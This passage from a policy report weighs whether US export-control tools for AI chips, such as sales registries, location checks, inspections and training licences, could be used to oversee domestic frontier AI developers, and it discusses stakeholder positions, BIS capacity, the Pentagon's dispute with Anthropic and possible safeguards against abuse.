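Civil-liberties groups have resisted several older rules that these tools resemble. The ACLU was among those who challenged the bank-reporting law in *Shultz*, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation represented Daniel Bernstein against the encryption rules. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology helped lead a letter to the Commerce Secretary defending openly published models. These groups are concerned with government power over private people and publishers, so they have less reason to object to a count of chips owned by Meta than to a log of an engineer's internet addresses. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports California's law on disclosing training data. These groups could accept a narrow reporting duty, but would probably fight a requirement to get permission before training a model, or the copying of network traffic.

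AI safety groups are the most consistent supporters of both uses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act. In an April letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Congress to give BIS another $215 million. Better-funded export enforcement would give BIS registries, inspectors and technical staff that a later law could put to domestic use, so opponents of domestic oversight also have reason to scrutinize the export bills.

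| Who | Tools used abroad | Similar tools at home |
|---|---|---|
| Trump White House | Supports limits on Chinese access, and location checks | Prefers voluntary testing; Sacks opposes an approval system |
| Hawley and Warner | Support stronger controls | Support testing of models before release |
| Nvidia | Opposed the Diffusion Rule; now runs its own tracking | A sales register would cost it little, a training limit much more |
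| Microsoft | Opposed the limits on middle-group countries | Proposed licences for AI data centres in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Wanted the Diffusion Rule tightened | Wants compulsory testing and a power to block training |
| OpenAI | Wanted a revised Diffusion Rule | For licences in 2023, against approvals in 2025, for pacing in 2026 |
| Civil-liberties groups | Fought the encryption rules | Likely to accept narrow reports and resist permission to train |
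| AI safety groups | Support tracking and more money for BIS | Support oversight of developers |

The White House and Microsoft rows show the two opposite patterns. Those in the table agree most on knowing who has the chips, which almost none of them has a strong reason to oppose. They disagree about any power to stop a training run.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, although AI does not seem to have decided many races.

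President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans, to override him. A bill on Chinese subsidiaries and smuggled chips might win Republican votes, and so might an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. A licence requirement for training models inside the United States would be much harder to pass, whether as a separate bill or as a defence bill amendment.

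Congressional committees don't need the president to subpoena a developer's records of its largest training runs, or to ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold to each American buyer. Courts usually uphold such demands when Congress needs the information to write laws. A subpoena provides information from only one point in time, so it can't replace regular reports, but it would show Congress what those reports might contain before it voted on whether to require them.

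### BIS's staff and record

BIS has more experience with AI chips than any other agency, but it is already short of staff. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year and 25 officials overseas. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said the unit was "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than it could handle. By the estimate cited earlier, smugglers took more than 450,000 AI chips to China in two years, about 1,500 for every position in the unit.

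The administration wants to enlarge it quickly:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The totals for the whole bureau come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the rest from Kessler. The new staff would include 290 more agents within the United States, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

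Congress may well approve less. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and got about three-quarters of that. The White House can also withhold money that Congress has approved. In March 2025 it withheld $20 million from BIS, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, and senators from both parties objected. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. An overseer of AI developers would need steadier funding than this, because companies could wait for a year when its budget was low.

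BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's figures. The largest cases he listed were a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment and a $95 million penalty for Cadence over design software. Both are large, well-documented companies, as frontier developers are. On AI chip smuggling, he cited the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, which is important but has not yet led to a conviction. In the Megaspeed inquiry, at least four months passed between the start of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records, longer than the 90-day training run in the earlier example.

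Domestic inspections need not take many people. If four inspectors spent a week at each of 60 very large sites every year, the visits would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff. Even if preparation and follow-up tripled that, the total would be about 16, or 5% of the present enforcement unit. It would be harder to find people who can read a training log and judge whether a claim of 20% utilisation is true. BIS's agents learn to trace shipments and shell companies, and the 2027 request includes just 38 engineers and technical experts for all its export work.

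The bureau's way of working may not suit the oversight of frontier AI either. Powers (2026) reports in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. That might be sensible for dealing with smugglers, but a regulator of frontier models has to talk to developers constantly, because what a reported number means depends on technical choices that change every few months.

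### Who wrote the November rule

When BIS released its remote-access rule in November, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. That was very unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

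The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain why it had lost control of its own rule. Its leaders may have disagreed with the policy, or the White House may have lost confidence in Commerce during the Megaspeed affair. The Senate Banking Committee has since authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Either a policy disagreement or a loss of confidence would matter for domestic use, because if Congress gave BIS power over American data centres for its expertise, officials elsewhere could end up deciding how to use that power.

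Policy can also change faster than agencies can write rules. The day after the new rule took effect, Trump said the United States was not allowing data centres to go into other countries and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that moved them there. The rule, however, allows American companies to put chips in Malaysia, subject to monthly reporting. EconoTimes notes that Trump gave no details and had not briefed his own officials.

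### CAISI or a new office

CAISI has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its staff know what to ask developers, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. But it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. It has no agents and cannot issue its own subpoenas. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, about a twelfth of what BIS's enforcement unit has now. Even if its budget has doubled since, CAISI could not run a national inspection programme.

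Giving CAISI the power to punish developers could also damage the work it does well, because developers may be more cautious about sharing unfinished models with an organization that can fine them.

Dividing the work among three bodies would make more sense. BIS could collect sales records and check where chips are, because it already does this for exports and has legal authority for part of it. CAISI could test models and advise on what the reports mean. The power to demand reports from developers and issue orders would go to a separate office, such as the Under Secretary for AI Security that the FRONTIER Act would create. The three bodies would need permission to share their data. All three would be in the Commerce Department, so a single Secretary, or the White House, could still direct them.

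### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Critics fear that officials would use such powers against a company for political or commercial reasons. They can cite a 2026 dispute as an example, although it did not involve chips.

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant "supply chain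 risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the government usually gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic, an American company, after a disagreement over contract terms. The domestic use of export controls is a close parallel, since in both cases officials use a power normally reserved for foreign threats against an American developer.

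Judges have disagreed about whether this was an abuse. The department made two designations under different rules. A federal judge in California ruled on one in August, finding that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government by two votes to one on the other, which was made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

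Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The ruling also worried other companies. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, gave its reaction in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

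The government had a fair argument that it may choose its own suppliers, as a customer who dislikes a product's terms normally can. A regulator's power is different because the company can't switch to another regulator. Anthropic lost its defence work because of the designation, but it could still train models and sell them to everyone else. If the government had also been able to suspend a data-centre licence, it could have threatened the sites where Anthropic trains, and the threat alone might have been enough to change the contract.

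The courts might not have stopped this in time. The California decision came 178 days after Hegseth's determination and the Washington decision 206 days after, about twice the length of the example training run. A judge can sometimes suspend an order sooner. But the Washington majority deferred to the department's fear of what a company might do in future, and judges might defer in the same way to an order based on an "imminent catastrophic risk".

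Requiring developers to report information is less dangerous than requiring them to get permission, though officials could misuse the reports too. Reports of training dates and cluster sizes would show the Pentagon how dependent a developer was on a particular site or provider. Officials could also leak a report to embarrass a company or help its rival.

### Distrust abroad

Foreign buyers have a similar worry about the chips themselves. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China published no evidence of any. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because they wanted those companies to buy Chinese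 chips.

Countries friendlier to the United States may also hesitate. Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. The amount of business at stake is hard to estimate. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, ITIF forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The industry kept growing very fast, so buyers' distrust may matter less than their lack of good alternatives. Chinese chips could eventually become a good alternative.

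Domestic use could reduce or increase this distrust. If American operators had to answer the same location checks as operators in Malaysia, Beijing would find it harder to describe the feature as a weapon against foreigners. But if Congress required chips that stop working without a renewable licence, foreign buyers would know that every new Nvidia chip contained an off-switch, whatever American law said about using it abroad. Sales records, inspections and developers' reports do not require any change to the chips.

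### What safeguards could do

Proponents of these tools have proposed many safeguards. Sastry and colleagues (2024) would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, use methods that protect privacy, and review the controls regularly. They would also impose controls in advance only when the dangers are serious enough to justify them, and add procedural protections against abuse. The proposals for location checks, chip licences and AI inspectors described earlier also include safeguards, such as outside operators, shared control of signing keys and wiped memories.

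Most of these measures limit what officials can learn. They would not have helped in Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth, who needed no secret data to act against the company. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders and the defined process that Amodei wants for any decision to block training are more useful protections, but even these depend on how closely a court examines the government's reasons.

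Congress could go further by listing the only grounds on which an official may suspend a training run, and expressly excluding a company's refusal to accept contract terms or its public criticism of the government. It could forbid the overseer from sharing its records with officials who buy AI for the government. It could also make suspension orders expire within days unless a judge approves them, so the government, rather than the company, would have to go to court.

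None of this would prevent another designation like Anthropic's, because the Pentagon acted under procurement rules that an AI oversight law would normally leave in place. To prevent one, Congress would have to amend those rules too.
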